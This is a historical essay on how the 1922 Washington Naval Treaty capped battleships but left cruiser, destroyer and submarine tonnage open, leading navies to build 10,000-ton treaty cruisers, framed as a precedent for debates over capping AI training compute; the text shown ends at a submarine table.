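# Cruiser competition after the Washington Naval Treaty, and its use as a precedent for a cap on AI training compute

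## What the 1922 treaty capped and what it left open

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because the five powers capped battleships, which were then the measure of naval strength, and kept competing in ships they had left uncapped. Some people expect a cap on the computing power used to train AI models to have the same result.

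### The ships and the race to build them

Battleships carried the heaviest guns and the thickest armour, and were built to fight other battleships. Battlecruisers had guns of similar size but gave up some armour for speed. The two types together were called capital ships. Cruisers were smaller, fast ships with the range for long voyages. They scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Destroyers were smaller still, carried torpedoes and hunted submarines. Submarines had done most of their damage in the First World War by sinking merchant ships. People at the time called cruisers, destroyers and submarines auxiliary vessels. Some officials also included aircraft carriers, though these were so new that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental.

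Capital ships were the expensive part of naval rivalry, and in 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all had large programmes in hand. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), which contains the Washington conference's opening speeches and the American plan, gives the numbers. The United States had fifteen capital ships under construction, which would have come to 618,000 tons, and had already spent more than $330 million on them. Britain had four in hand, totalling 172,000 tons. Japan had seven under way or with the material assembled, totalling 289,100 tons, and planned eight more. The official report of New Zealand's delegate, Salmond's *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), put the cost of each new British ship at about £10 million. Salmond wrote that such ships began to go out of date as soon as they were finished, because rivals answered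 with more powerful ones. He thought the treaty's main purpose was to save money.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that all three countries scrap these ships and many older ones, and start no new capital ships for ten years. The delegates based each navy's limit on the ships it already had, which gave a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. A division by defensive need would have favoured Britain, as Salmond explained, and a division by wealth would have favoured the United States.

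Japan wanted a ratio of 10:10:7. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Japan gave way after the others let it keep the Mutsu, a new battleship that Hughes had put on the scrap list, and Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify their Pacific possessions. The final text also let the United States finish two of its fifteen ships and Britain build two new ones. France and Italy were each limited to a third of the British and American figure.

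### The terms

The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets two kinds of limit. A total limit caps a navy's combined tonnage in one category of ship. A per-ship limit caps the size or gun calibre of each ship, however many a navy builds. Capital ships and aircraft carriers were subject to both. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines had no total limit.

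| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Total limit: capital ships | Total limit: carriers | Total limit: cruisers, destroyers, submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 | None |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 | None |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 | None |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

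The capital-ship totals are ceilings on replacement tonnage, so the fleets of 1922 do not match them. Britain began well above its ceiling and would come down to it as new ships replaced old ones. Salmond expected the process to end in 1942, with fifteen capital ships each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan.

Until then the main restraint was the building holiday. No power could lay down a capital ship before 12 November 1931, apart from the two new British ships and some French and Italian tonnage that the treaty allowed in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Once the holiday ended, a navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion. The delegates also limited the rebuilding of old battleships, since that was the obvious way around the limits on new ones. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. Only France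 and Italy could change the main guns or the side armour, with an exception for one British ship whose refit had already begun.

The per-ship limits depend on how the treaty sorts ships into categories.

| Category | What falls into it | Largest ship (tons) | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | A warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun above 8 inches | 35,000 | 16 inches |
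| Aircraft carrier | A warship of more than 10,000 tons, built exclusively to carry aircraft that can take off from it and land on it | 27,000, or 33,000 for two ships | 8 inches |
| Every other warship (Articles XI and XII) | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines and the rest | 10,000 | 8 inches |

These are tons of standard displacement, which the treaty defines as the weight of the finished ship, ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition, stores and drinking water aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The ton is the British one of 2,240 pounds. Since fuel did not count, a navy could fill a ship's tanks for a Pacific crossing without using any treaty tonnage. Ships already complete kept the rating their own country had given them.

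The definition of a capital ship and the limits in Articles XI and XII use the same two thresholds, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A cruiser exactly at both limits counted against no total. One more ton or a slightly larger gun made it a capital ship, which counted against its owner's tonnage total and could not be laid down during the holiday. Similarly, a carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not meet the treaty's definition of a carrier, so it did not count against the carrier total.

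Articles XI and XII apply to every warship that is neither a capital ship nor a carrier, so Salmond was slightly wrong to write that destroyers and submarines were free of any restriction, even on their size. He was right in practice, since the French navy reckoned on about 1,000 tons for a submarine, a tenth of the 10,000-ton limit.

To enforce its limits, the treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid down and completed a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to give the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. It did not provide for inspections. The treaty was to remain in force until at least the end of 1936, and it required a conference after eight years to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for changes.

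### Why cruisers, destroyers and submarines escaped

Hughes had meant to cap cruisers. His plan allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of carriers. Japan's limits were 270,000, 54,000 and 48,000 tons. The plan exempted little beyond supply ships, tugs and similar craft, and small vessels that were slow or lightly armed. Its one large omission was naval aircraft, which the Americans thought impracticable to limit because anyone could easily adapt certain commercial types for war.

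These totals were part of the reasoning behind the battleship cap. Harding and Hughes list, among the principles of the plan, that capital-ship tonnage should serve as the measure of a navy's strength, with auxiliary vessels in proportion to it. Capital-ship tonnage can measure the strength of a whole fleet only if the auxiliaries stay in proportion. In a series of steps over about six weeks, the conference dropped the requirement of proportion but kept capital-ship tonnage as the measure.

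Britain was the first to object. On 15 November, three days after Hughes spoke, Arthur Balfour accepted the capital-ship ratio for the British Empire, but his delegation wanted Britain to remain free to build cruisers and other auxiliary vessels as it chose. Douglas attributes this to the two navies' different purposes. Britain needed many escorts for its worldwide trade routes, while the American navy's first task was to defend the continental United States. Balfour also thought the submarine allowance was too large, and British experts soon suggested halving it to 45,000 tons.

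France objected next, over its own share. After Hughes appealed personally to the French premier, Aristide Briand, France accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused the same proportion for other types of ship. According to a Press Association cable of 20 December, *France Accepts Ratio*, France regarded cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines as defensive and wanted to keep them outside the agreement.

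Two days later the powers debated the submarine in full, and Britain asked the others to abolish it. Lord Lee, the head of the Admiralty, argued that the submarine's real use was against merchant ships. He offered to scrap the whole British submarine fleet, about 80,000 tons, if the others did the same. By Salmond's account, Germany had on average kept no more than nine or ten submarines at work near the British coast at any one time during the war, and Britain had needed at least three thousand vessels to deal with them.

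No other power supported Britain's proposal to abolish submarines. Albert Sarraut, for France, called the submarine an excellent defence for a country with few battleships, and pointed to what France had just given up in capital ships. Italy, Japan and the United States also wanted to keep submarines, which American naval advisers saw as a way to hold on to distant Pacific islands. A few years later, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* complained that people had come to blame France alone for the outcome. The complaint is fair on the question of abolition.

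On 24 December Hughes declared the abolition of submarines hopeless and proposed a lower cap instead. The Admiralty gave the details to the UK Parliament in February 1922, in answer to a question. The United States and Britain would each have 60,000 tons of submarines, while Japan would stay at its existing 31,452 tons, France at 31,391 and Italy at 21,000. This would have been a real cut for the Americans, who had 94,600 tons built or building. Britain agreed at once. Japan held out for the 54,000 tons of the first plan. Italy would accept only if France did, and on equal terms. The French delegates referred the proposal to Paris.

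France answered on 28 December that it would take no less than 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary vessels. The 330,000 figure comes from United Press Association cables sent from Washington that day; Douglas, working from the conference record, gives 350,000. Either figure was far outside the American scheme. At a third of the British and American allowance, France would have had about 150,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 30,000 tons of submarines. It was asking for more than twice that tonnage of cruisers and destroyers and three times that tonnage of submarines. Its submarine fleet would have equalled the largest that Hughes had originally proposed for any country.

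Balfour replied that a battle fleet of 175,000 tons could not need 90,000 tons of submarines, and that so many could only be meant for attacking merchant shipping. He said that if they were going to exist a few miles from the British coast, his government would accept no limit on the ships that could fight them. The Spectator (1922) reported the same reservation in early January, saying that Britain would build whatever auxiliary craft it thought necessary.

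This reservation was much wider than it sounds. Balfour had set it out in a letter to Hughes the evening before, using the phrase anti-submarine vessels, which Douglas remarks could cover almost every warship except capital ships and carriers. The British cabinet understood it that way. As Balfour began to press for the abolition of submarines, Winston Churchill, then a minister, sent him a secret dispatch that became public only in 1930. Churchill expected abolition to fail, and wrote that if it did, Britain must insist on "absolute freedom" over the number and type of all vessels under about 10,000 tons, even if the conference broke up over it.

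Hughes said that more submarines would mean more ships to hunt them, and he doubted that any meaningful limitation was still possible. Japan regretted the failure and said it would have preferred the American totals. The same day, the delegates accepted that they could not agree and abandoned the proposed totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

Douglas treats the submarine as the obstacle on which everything else depended. The order of events partly supports him. France's demand ended the bargaining, and Churchill's dispatch tied Britain's claim to freedom in cruisers to the survival of the submarine. But Britain had asked for that freedom on 15 November, before France had refused anything. A settlement on submarines would have removed Britain's best public argument against a cruiser total, but Britain would still have had long trade routes. It probably would not have accepted parity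 with the United States in cruisers merely because France had agreed to build fewer submarines.

The treaty limited the size of each cruiser and its guns, but not a navy's total cruiser tonnage. The committee turned to the calibre of cruiser guns on the afternoon of 28 December, and in January it settled on a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8 inches, as Press Association's *Cruiser Maximum* reported. Hughes's original plan had included the gun limit as a supplement to limits on total tonnage. Carriers were the only type outside the battle fleet to keep a total limit, which had risen from 80,000 tons to 135,000 for each of the two largest navies.

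The men who made the treaty knew what it lacked. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the US Navy, concluded a week before the French refusal that the powers would have to agree on capital ships and give up on limiting submarine tonnage. The cable of 28 December described the capital-ship ratio as practically the only result of the naval talks. Salmond told his government in July 1922 that the treaty did not limit the number or combined tonnage of cruisers, but he worried more about the lack of limits on aircraft, which he thought the battleship's most formidable future enemy. Captain Dudley Knox of the US Navy suspected that the failure to limit submarines had cancelled out whatever the limits on battleships and carriers achieved. By 1927, when the powers were about to negotiate over cruisers again, Time was blaming the 10,000-ton limit for a new type of "super-cruiser".

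## How the 10,000-ton limit became the standard cruiser

By the end of 1926 all five signatories were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The treaty left them free to build 5,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns, much as Britain had done during the war. The navies built to the maximum because the treaty set a per-ship limit on cruisers but no total limit.

Under a limit on total tonnage, a navy that builds bigger ships must build fewer of them. With 150,000 tons of cruisers to build, it can have fifteen ships of 10,000 tons or thirty of 5,000. Without a total limit, it can build bigger ships without building fewer, if it has the money. The per-ship limit also removed one of the risks of building big. Before the war, navies trying to outdo each other had built cruisers of up to about 15,000 tons, with guns of up to 10 inches, and whoever built the biggest could expect a rival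 to overtake it. After 1922 no rival could lawfully build a cruiser larger than 10,000 tons or give it guns above 8 inches, so a ship at both limits was safe from being outclassed while the treaty lasted. A smaller cruiser always risked meeting one of these ships. The limit therefore became the normal size, and the ships became known as treaty cruisers.

This reasoning assumes that cruisers will fight other cruisers, that size and gun calibre will decide the fight, and that the navy can pay for the ships. Officers disagreed about the second assumption, and Britain had great trouble paying.

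### Why 10,000 tons and 8 inches

The limits suited both Britain's existing Hawkins-class cruisers and a design that the US Navy wanted. The Hawkins class, designed in 1915 to protect merchant shipping on distant routes, carried seven 7.5-inch guns on just under 10,000 tons. Britain wanted to keep these ships and to stop anyone from building a much larger cruiser that could hunt them down.

The US Navy began studying large cruisers in 1918 because it had nothing to match the Hawkins class. It also had to plan for a war across the Pacific, where it had few bases. A discussion thread, *AHC/WI*, quotes the naval historian Norman Friedman on what followed. In January 1920 the American admiral Henry Mayo told a British officer that no smaller cruiser could carry enough fuel to be much use in the Pacific. That year the General Board, a committee of senior officers advising the navy secretary, asked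 for thirty such cruisers with 8-inch guns within three years. The government was unenthusiastic, and even a reduced plan for five ships failed in 1921.

American officers had asked for a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns almost two years before the Washington conference, but no navy had laid one down by then. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) therefore goes too far in crediting the conference with creating the type. The delegates also needed a limit on cruisers to protect the battleship agreement. Without one, a navy could have built ships of 15,000 or 20,000 tons and called them cruisers, which would have made the pause in building capital ships pointless.

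Most admirals thought the difference between an 8-inch gun and a 6-inch gun was decisive. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch shell. It also carries farther and pierces thicker armour. Earl Beatty, the First Sea Lord (the professional head of the Royal Navy), argued that a ship with 8-inch guns could crush one with 6-inch or even 7.5-inch guns without facing the same danger. He said that sending a 7.5-inch ship against an 8-inch one was "courting disaster", and none of Britain's existing cruisers had a gun larger than 7.5 inches (Maurer 2012).

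Beatty probably exaggerated, since by the same rule of thumb a 7.5-inch shell weighs about four-fifths as much as an 8-inch one. Crews could also load 6-inch guns by hand and fire them faster. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, calculated in 1929 that 6-inch guns could deliver the same weight of shell as 8-inch guns and were just as effective at normal battle ranges. He valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, according to Braisted (1991), *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Like Beatty, Jones was not neutral. He was advising on how to weigh American 8-inch cruisers against British 6-inch ones, and a high value for the smaller gun helped the American case. The Admiralty, however, followed Beatty's view when it ordered its new cruisers in 1924.

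### The five navies' ships

Japan was the first to start building, with cruisers well below the tonnage limit. Its designers had drawn up the Furutaka class before the Washington conference, and the navy laid down both ships at the end of 1922. Each had six guns of 7.9 inches, which other navies counted as 8-inch, on a declared 7,100 tons. The two ships of the Aoba class, also with six guns each, followed early in 1924. Later that year Japan went to the full 10,000 tons with the Myoko class, four ships with ten guns and twelve torpedo tubes each. Four more ships of that size, the Takao class, followed in 1927 and 1928. Maurer writes that Japanese planners saw cruisers and other auxiliary vessels as a way to offset the 60 per cent ratio they had accepted in battleships.

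Britain changed its plans in response. DesRosiers (1966), in *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*, describes a modest programme of 6-inch cruisers that the Admiralty put to the government in 1923. That year it became clear that the other powers meant to build up to the Washington limits, and Beatty insisted that Britain must not be outclassed. Admiral Roger Keyes, the deputy chief of the naval staff, cited Japan's new 10,000-ton cruisers and asked for a design of "the most powerful … cruiser within the Washington Treaty terms". DesRosiers had no access to the government's files and took his description of the 6-inch programme from a biography of Beatty, but the quotation from Keyes supports his account. That account is the best evidence that the limit itself made cruisers larger, because the Admiralty gave up its plan for smaller ships when rivals began building the largest that the treaty allowed.

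The result was the County class, thirteen ships in three groups (seven Kents, four Londons and two Norfolks). Two of the Kents were for Australia. Each ship had eight 8-inch guns and a long, high hull for ocean voyages, which left little weight for armour. The side plating was an inch thick, enough to keep out splinters but not shells, and thicker boxes of armour protected the magazines.

France had also started with smaller guns, laying down three 6.1-inch cruisers in 1922 and 1923. In October 1924 it began Duquesne, the first of two 10,000-ton ships with eight 8-inch guns, high speed and almost no armour. The four Suffren-type ships that followed, one a year from 1926, gave up some speed for protection. Italy, France's rival in the Mediterranean, laid down the fast and thinly armoured Trento and Trieste in 1925. Italy's Zara class, begun in 1929, was slower and much better protected.

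The United States was the last to start building. Congress authorised eight ships in 1924, but the navy did not lay down the first, Pensacola, until October 1926. Pensacola and Salt Lake City each had ten 8-inch guns and armour that could not stop an 8-inch shell. The six ships of the Northampton class, all begun in 1928, had nine guns each. According to Braisted, the General Board ranked the treaty cruiser second only to the capital ship. It opposed dividing cruisers into classes, because the United States might then have to build smaller ships without the range it needed. The US Navy had also wanted a cruiser of about this size since 1920, so the American ships are weaker evidence than the British ones that the limit itself led navies to build 10,000-ton cruisers.

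The table counts cruisers with 7.9-inch or 8-inch guns. It leaves out pre-war armoured cruisers and the Hawkins class, which had 7.5-inch guns. For France and Italy, it also leaves out ships approved but not yet begun.

| Navy | Start of 1922 | Mid-1927 | April 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | 2 complete, 8 building, 2 approved | 8 complete, 4 building |
| British Empire | None | 12 building, 2 approved | 11 complete, 4 building |
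| United States | None | 2 building, 6 approved | 2 complete, 8 building, 13 approved |
| France | None | 4 building | 3 complete, 3 building |
| Italy | None | 2 building | 2 complete, 3 building |

In a little over eight years, the five navies went from having none of these ships to having 48 complete or under construction. All but six were nominally 10,000 tons, though the first American ships were about 900 tons lighter and several Japanese and Italian ones were over the limit. A 1929 act of Congress approved the thirteen ships that the United States had not yet begun in 1930.

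These figures differ from those that Time gave American readers in the summer of 1927, which were 14 of the new cruisers for Britain, 4 for Japan, 3 for France, and 2 each for Italy and the United States. None of the British ships entered service until 1928, and Britain had not yet laid down two of them when Time wrote that it "already has" fourteen. The total is right if it counts all thirteen Counties and York, a smaller 8-inch cruiser that Britain had just begun. Braisted gives 13 for the British Empire, which matches the Counties alone.

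The larger difference is over Japan. The magazine's four ships are probably the Myoko class, since it was describing 10,000-ton cruisers. That leaves out the four smaller Japanese ships, two of them already in service, and the four Takaos. Braisted counts eight Japanese ships building or projected, which are the Myokos and Takaos together. By the magazine's count, Britain had more than three times as many of the new cruisers as Japan. Including the smaller ships and the approved ones, the totals are 14 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The count for France was off by one, probably because France had laid down its fourth ship only that June.

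### Seventy cruisers and the Treasury

The treaty cruiser was most awkward for Britain, because Britain wanted more cruisers than any other country. After the war its naval staff thought eighty were essential, then lowered the figure to seventy as the battle fleet shrank. At least sixty of the seventy were to be no more than fifteen years old.

DesRosiers explains that the Admiralty arrived at seventy by counting five cruisers for every three capital ships, which made twenty-five for the fifteen capital ships the treaty would eventually leave Britain, and adding forty-five to protect trade. The number for trade protection depended on the length of the shipping routes and the amount of traffic, because a few raiders could do great damage and the navy needed a sufficient force wherever one might attack. DesRosiers regards the total as somewhat arbitrary, though modest beside the 104 cruisers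 the navy had at the end of the war.

The Admiralty thus based the number of its trade cruisers on geography, regardless of what other countries built. But the size of its cruisers did depend on foreign ships. Naval planners wanted every cruiser with the battle fleet to at least match the enemy's in gunpower, and a cruiser on a trade route might also meet a ship with 8-inch guns. Once Japan started building such ships, Britain could not easily offset its need for many cruisers by keeping each one small.

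In the 1920s, Winston Churchill counted 43 British cruisers less than ten years old, totaling 236,140 tons, or about 5,500 tons each. Seventy ships of that size would total 385,000 tons, compared with 700,000 for seventy treaty cruisers. A 1929 estimate put the cost of a County-class cruiser at about £2.18 million, so seventy would have cost over £150 million. The Admiralty did not want all seventy to be that large, and by 1927 it was considering about fifteen. But every cruiser it began between 1924 and 1929 had 8-inch guns.

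Many of the existing ships also needed replacing at about the same time, because Britain had built so many during the war. In January 1924 Leo Amery, the outgoing Conservative minister for the navy, told Parliament that Britain would have to lay down about fifty-two cruisers in the next ten years, or roughly five a year. His government had proposed eight for that year, but the Labour government that replaced it approved five.

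The Conservatives returned to office in November, with Churchill as Chancellor of the Exchequer. In 1921 he had wanted Britain to have complete freedom to build cruisers, but now he had to find the money for them, and he wanted to cut income tax. Beatty hoped to start six cruisers in the financial year 1925-26. Churchill proposed to spread the programme over twice as long, and by February Beatty feared that the government would approve no cruisers at all that year.

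According to Maurer, Churchill argued that war with Japan was very unlikely. Japan, on the other side of the world, could not threaten Britain's survival as Germany had. Britain had 43 modern cruisers to Japan's 20. British yards could also build faster than Japan's, so Britain would do better to wait, see what rivals were building and then produce something better. The Foreign Office agreed that war was unlikely, and one of its senior officials thought that building against Japan would be provocative and dangerous.

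The Admiralty did not trust Japan to remain peaceful, and it put little weight on Britain's lead of 43 cruisers to 20. If Beatty was right about gunnery, Britain's older ships would lose to the new Japanese ones. Much of the argument about the size of Britain's lead therefore depended on how much a cruiser with 6-inch guns was worth in battle.

The treaty had weakened Churchill's argument for waiting. Before the war, Britain could answer a rival's new ship with a bigger one. The Myokos were already nominally at the limit, so a later British cruiser could improve on them only by making better use of the same 10,000 tons. But the treaty also made waiting less dangerous, since Japan could not lawfully build a larger type. Churchill did not suggest saving money with weaker ships, and called it stupid to deliberately build weapons inferior to an enemy's. He and Beatty disagreed about how many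 cruisers Britain needed and how soon, but both thought the British ships should match the Japanese ones.

In February the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, referred the question to a cabinet committee, which met between twenty-five and thirty times. By July the Board of Admiralty was prepared to resign. In a letter about the crisis dated 23 July 1925, Richard Casey, who represented the Australian prime minister in London, wrote that the whole cabinet was on Churchill's side except Balfour, Amery and, to some extent, Baldwin (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade [DFAT], 1925).

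The letter's notes, drawn from Casey's cables, describe the bargaining. The Admiralty wanted four cruisers that year, three a year until 1929 and then four a year until 1933. The Treasury wanted to delay the whole programme by a year, which meant starting none that year. On 20 July Churchill seemed ready to accept two. Two days later the cabinet agreed to four, followed by three a year. A press cable from London, *Severe Struggle Ended*, gives different figures for the Admiralty's demand, three in 1925 and four in 1926. Casey's figures are probably more reliable, since he was close to the negotiations and had a copy of Baldwin's announcement before Parliament heard it.

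Most of the cabinet supported Churchill, but he lost, mainly, it seems, because of threatened resignations. Casey told his prime minister that an Australian telegram of protest had been worth at least one cruiser. Casey was flattering the prime minister, who had sent the telegram, but Amery also called it very valuable.

The Admiralty had to find part of the money itself, so it refused naval officers a marriage allowance and ran down the dockyards at Pembroke and Rosyth. DesRosiers puts the whole programme, which included destroyers, submarines and smaller craft, at £58 million. Even so, the programme would not have kept the fleet at seventy for long. DesRosiers calculates that at the end of 1929 Britain would have had about sixty cruisers within the age limit and ten beyond it. Two years later, it would have had forty-eight within the limit and twenty-two beyond it. To keep sixty ships under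 fifteen years old, Britain needed to start building four a year indefinitely.

A 1925 agreement provided for sixteen cruisers over five years, but Britain had begun only eight by April 1930. The government cancelled two of the three ships planned for 1927 and one of the three planned for 1928. A new Labour government cancelled two more in January 1930.

### York and Exeter

Two of the eight cruisers that Britain did begin, York in 1927 and Exeter in 1928, were smaller than the treaty allowed. The Admiralty designed them at about 8,250 tons, with six 8-inch guns instead of the eight on a County-class cruiser, so that it could build six ships on the tonnage of five. They are counterexamples to the claim that a per-ship limit pushes every design up to the maximum.

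The estimates of 1929 show what Britain gained and lost by this.

| | Five Counties | Six ships of the York type |
|---|---|---|
| Combined tonnage | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| Estimated cost | £10.9 million | £10.8 million |
| 8-inch guns | 40 | 36 |

The smaller ship cost almost exactly as much per ton as a County and carried fewer guns for the money. Its advantage was that the same budget bought more ships, which could cover more places at once. This mattered to the Royal Navy, which wanted forty-five cruisers on the trade routes, but much less to Japan, which wanted cruisers mainly to strengthen its battle fleet.

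Six of the 48 ships were well under 10,000 tons. York and Exeter still had 8-inch guns, and the four early Japanese ships, at 7,100 tons, had guns of only slightly smaller calibre. This suggests that navies treated the gun limit as the real standard and would accept less tonnage to save money or because a design was older.

The count of 48 cannot prove this, because it includes only ships with guns of about 8 inches. The cruisers it leaves out are a fairer check. Neither Britain nor the United States began a 6-inch cruiser between the signing of the treaty and April 1930. France began three cruisers with 6.1-inch guns before it turned to 8-inch ships, and it began only one more afterwards, the training cruiser Jeanne d'Arc of 1928. The clearest exception is Italy, which laid down four small 6-inch cruisers in 1928 to hunt large French destroyers. Those destroyers had much lighter guns, so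 the usual reason for fitting 8-inch guns did not apply.

Britain made York and Exeter smaller so that it could build more cruisers, but it never got the extra ships because the cancellations took more out of the programme than the smaller design could add. When the Admiralty next ordered 8-inch cruisers, in May 1929, it ordered two and went back to the full-sized County hull, with more armour and less speed. The Labour government cancelled both the following January.

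## Carrier conversions, large destroyers and submarines

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It did limit the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, though small carriers did not count towards the limit, and a special clause allowed navies to convert some unwanted capital ships into carriers. Histories of the treaty nevertheless often list carriers with cruisers, large destroyers and submarines as the ships navies turned to when they could no longer build battleships.

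### Turning capital ships into carriers

A navy generally could not turn a ship on the scrap list back into a warship, but Article IX made an exception for carriers. Each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, instead of the usual 27,000, and could use two ships from its scrap list "in order to effect economy", according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States. The finished ships counted against the power's total carrier tonnage.

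The clause suited the United States, which had six battlecruisers of the Lexington class under construction. According to History of War's *Lexington class battlecruisers*, the navy began to consider converting them early in 1921, months before the conference. It was also studying new carriers, and Shipscribe, an online archive of American warship designs, lists a September 1921 plan for a 39,000-ton, 34-knot carrier. After the treaty, the navy converted the two battlecruisers nearest completion, Lexington and Saratoga, and cancelled the other four.

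The navy estimated that a new carrier would cost $27.1 million and a conversion $22.4 million. The conversion estimate left out the $6.7 million already spent on each hull. With that included, a converted ship would cost $2 million more than a new one.

The navy struggled to keep the converted ships within the treaty's weight limit. Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2*, a plan dated twelve days after the signing, lists the converted ship at exactly 33,000 tons by the treaty's definition, but the navy came to expect nearly 36,000. Halving the engine power would have solved the problem but made the ship about seven knots slower, which the navy would not accept. Instead, it used a rule that allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines on existing ships. The delegates had apparently meant this rule for later refits, but the Americans applied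 it to ships they were still building, and the other powers did not object.

The United States still counted the two ships at 33,000 tons each. *Carrier Evolution IV*, a history of carrier design, gives their combined tonnage as 66,000, which left 69,000 for future ships. About 6,000 tons therefore went uncounted, a little over 4 per cent of the American allowance.

Japan chose to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, Amagi and Akagi, into carriers. On 1 September 1923, two weeks after the treaty came into force, the Great Kanto earthquake wrecked Amagi's hull in the dockyard at Yokosuka. Article IX did not name the ships that a power could convert, so Japan was able to replace Amagi with Kaga, a battleship it had planned to scrap. *The Washington Naval Treaty*, by the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022), calls both ships battlecruisers, but Kaga was a battleship, shorter and slower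 than Akagi.

| Navy | Carrier | Original ship | Completed as a carrier | Declared tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lexington, Saratoga | Unfinished battlecruisers | 1927 | 33,000 each |
| Japan | Akagi | Unfinished battlecruiser | 1927 | 26,900 |
| Japan | Kaga | Unfinished battleship | 1928 | 26,900 |
| France | Béarn | Unfinished battleship, begun in 1914 | 1927 | About 22,000 |
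| Britain | Courageous, Glorious | Light battlecruisers that had served in the war | 1928 and 1930 | 22,500 each |

Only the United States made use of the 33,000-ton exception. Italy built no carriers.

Diversion occurs when a cap shifts money and effort from the capped category into an uncapped one. The conversions do not fit this definition, because carriers had their own cap and the treaty expressly allowed navies to make them by conversion. The American plans also show that the navy wanted large carriers before the treaty, and its September 1921 design was bigger than the ships it eventually got. For the extra 3,000 tons, however, the United States used a rule for a purpose its drafters do not seem to have intended.

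### The effect on naval aviation

Somogyi and Blanton argue that the battleship cap still helped carriers, because navies had used most of their battleship tonnage but little of their carrier tonnage, so a navy that wanted large new ships had room only for carriers. The political scientist Hedley Bull made a similar argument in 1973, according to the historian Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Bull held that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines. He warned that an American-Soviet agreement covering only intercontinental nuclear weapons could have a similar effect.

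Unused tonnage cannot fully explain why carrier aviation succeeded. France left almost two-thirds of its carrier allowance unused in the 1920s, and Italy left all of it. Britain and the United States had the same allowance of 135,000 tons, yet carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and was rather less successful in the Royal Navy. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, looks for the reasons in technology, operations and organisation.

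The treaty may have contributed to the British lag, because Britain already had four carriers built or building in 1921, which took up about 70,000 tons, half its allowance. Article VIII classed these ships as experimental and let Britain replace them before they were twenty years old, but the replacements had to fit within the same total. Somogyi and Blanton are therefore wrong to write that the treaty exempted experimental ships from its carrier limits. A British government short of money had little reason to scrap usable carriers to make room for better ones.

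The treaty also coincided with cuts in naval spending. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) treats the two as a single challenge that the British, Japanese and American navies faced while absorbing new technology. This overlap makes the treaty's own effect hard to isolate, but the treaty probably gave the United States and Japan large, fast carriers sooner than their governments would otherwise have paid for them.

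### Ryujo

After Akagi and Kaga, Japan had 27,200 tons of its carrier total left, enough for one more ship of the largest ordinary size. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward the total. Japan's first carrier, Hosho, was exempt at about 7,500 tons. In November 1929 Japan laid down a second small carrier, Ryujo, designed to fit the exemption.

The navy planned Ryujo as a ship of about 7,900 tons. To stay within that figure, the designers gave it a light hull, a single hangar, and no armour beyond some plating around the machinery and magazines. During construction, the navy doubled the required aircraft capacity to 48, so a second hangar had to be added on top of the first, on a hull less than 70 feet wide.

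The resulting ship, Ryujo, was top-heavy. It entered service in May 1933 and returned to the dockyard a year later for ballast, a stronger keel and bulges along the sides, after a Japanese torpedo boat with similar faults had capsized. In September 1935 a typhoon damaged the bridge and flight deck and flooded the hangar. By the end of the next refit the ship had reached 10,400 tons, above the limit it was designed to stay under. It could store 48 aircraft but operate only 37 at once. Somogyi and Blanton attribute the repeated modifications to design flaws, most of which came from trying to carry so many aircraft on such a light ship.

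The exemption ended five months after Japan laid Ryujo's keel, when the London treaty of April 1930 brought small carriers under the total. Japan completed no others of the type. No other navy built a carrier to fit the exemption in the eight years it was open, probably because a ship of that size could not carry enough aircraft to be worth the money.

### Submarines

In June 1922, four months after the signing, American naval intelligence surveyed what each power was building or planning in the ship types whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. Japan led, according to a newspaper cable, *Ships of Five Great Powers Compared* (Papers Past). Another newspaper report, in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, appears to draw on the same survey. It lists 50 destroyers and 75 submarines for Japan, 18 and 12 for France, and 18 and 4 for Italy.

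Japan probably planned most of the programme before the treaty, since four months is a short time to plan 125 ships. The survey also seems to have overestimated the programme. The Americans did not know the tonnage of 52 of the 75 submarines, and around the start of 1930 Japan had only 71 submarines of all ages, including those it was still building.

| Navy | Submarines complete, about January 1930 | Building or planned |
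|---|---|---|
| United States | 122 | 5 |
| Japan | 64 | 7 |
| British Empire | 53 | 13 |
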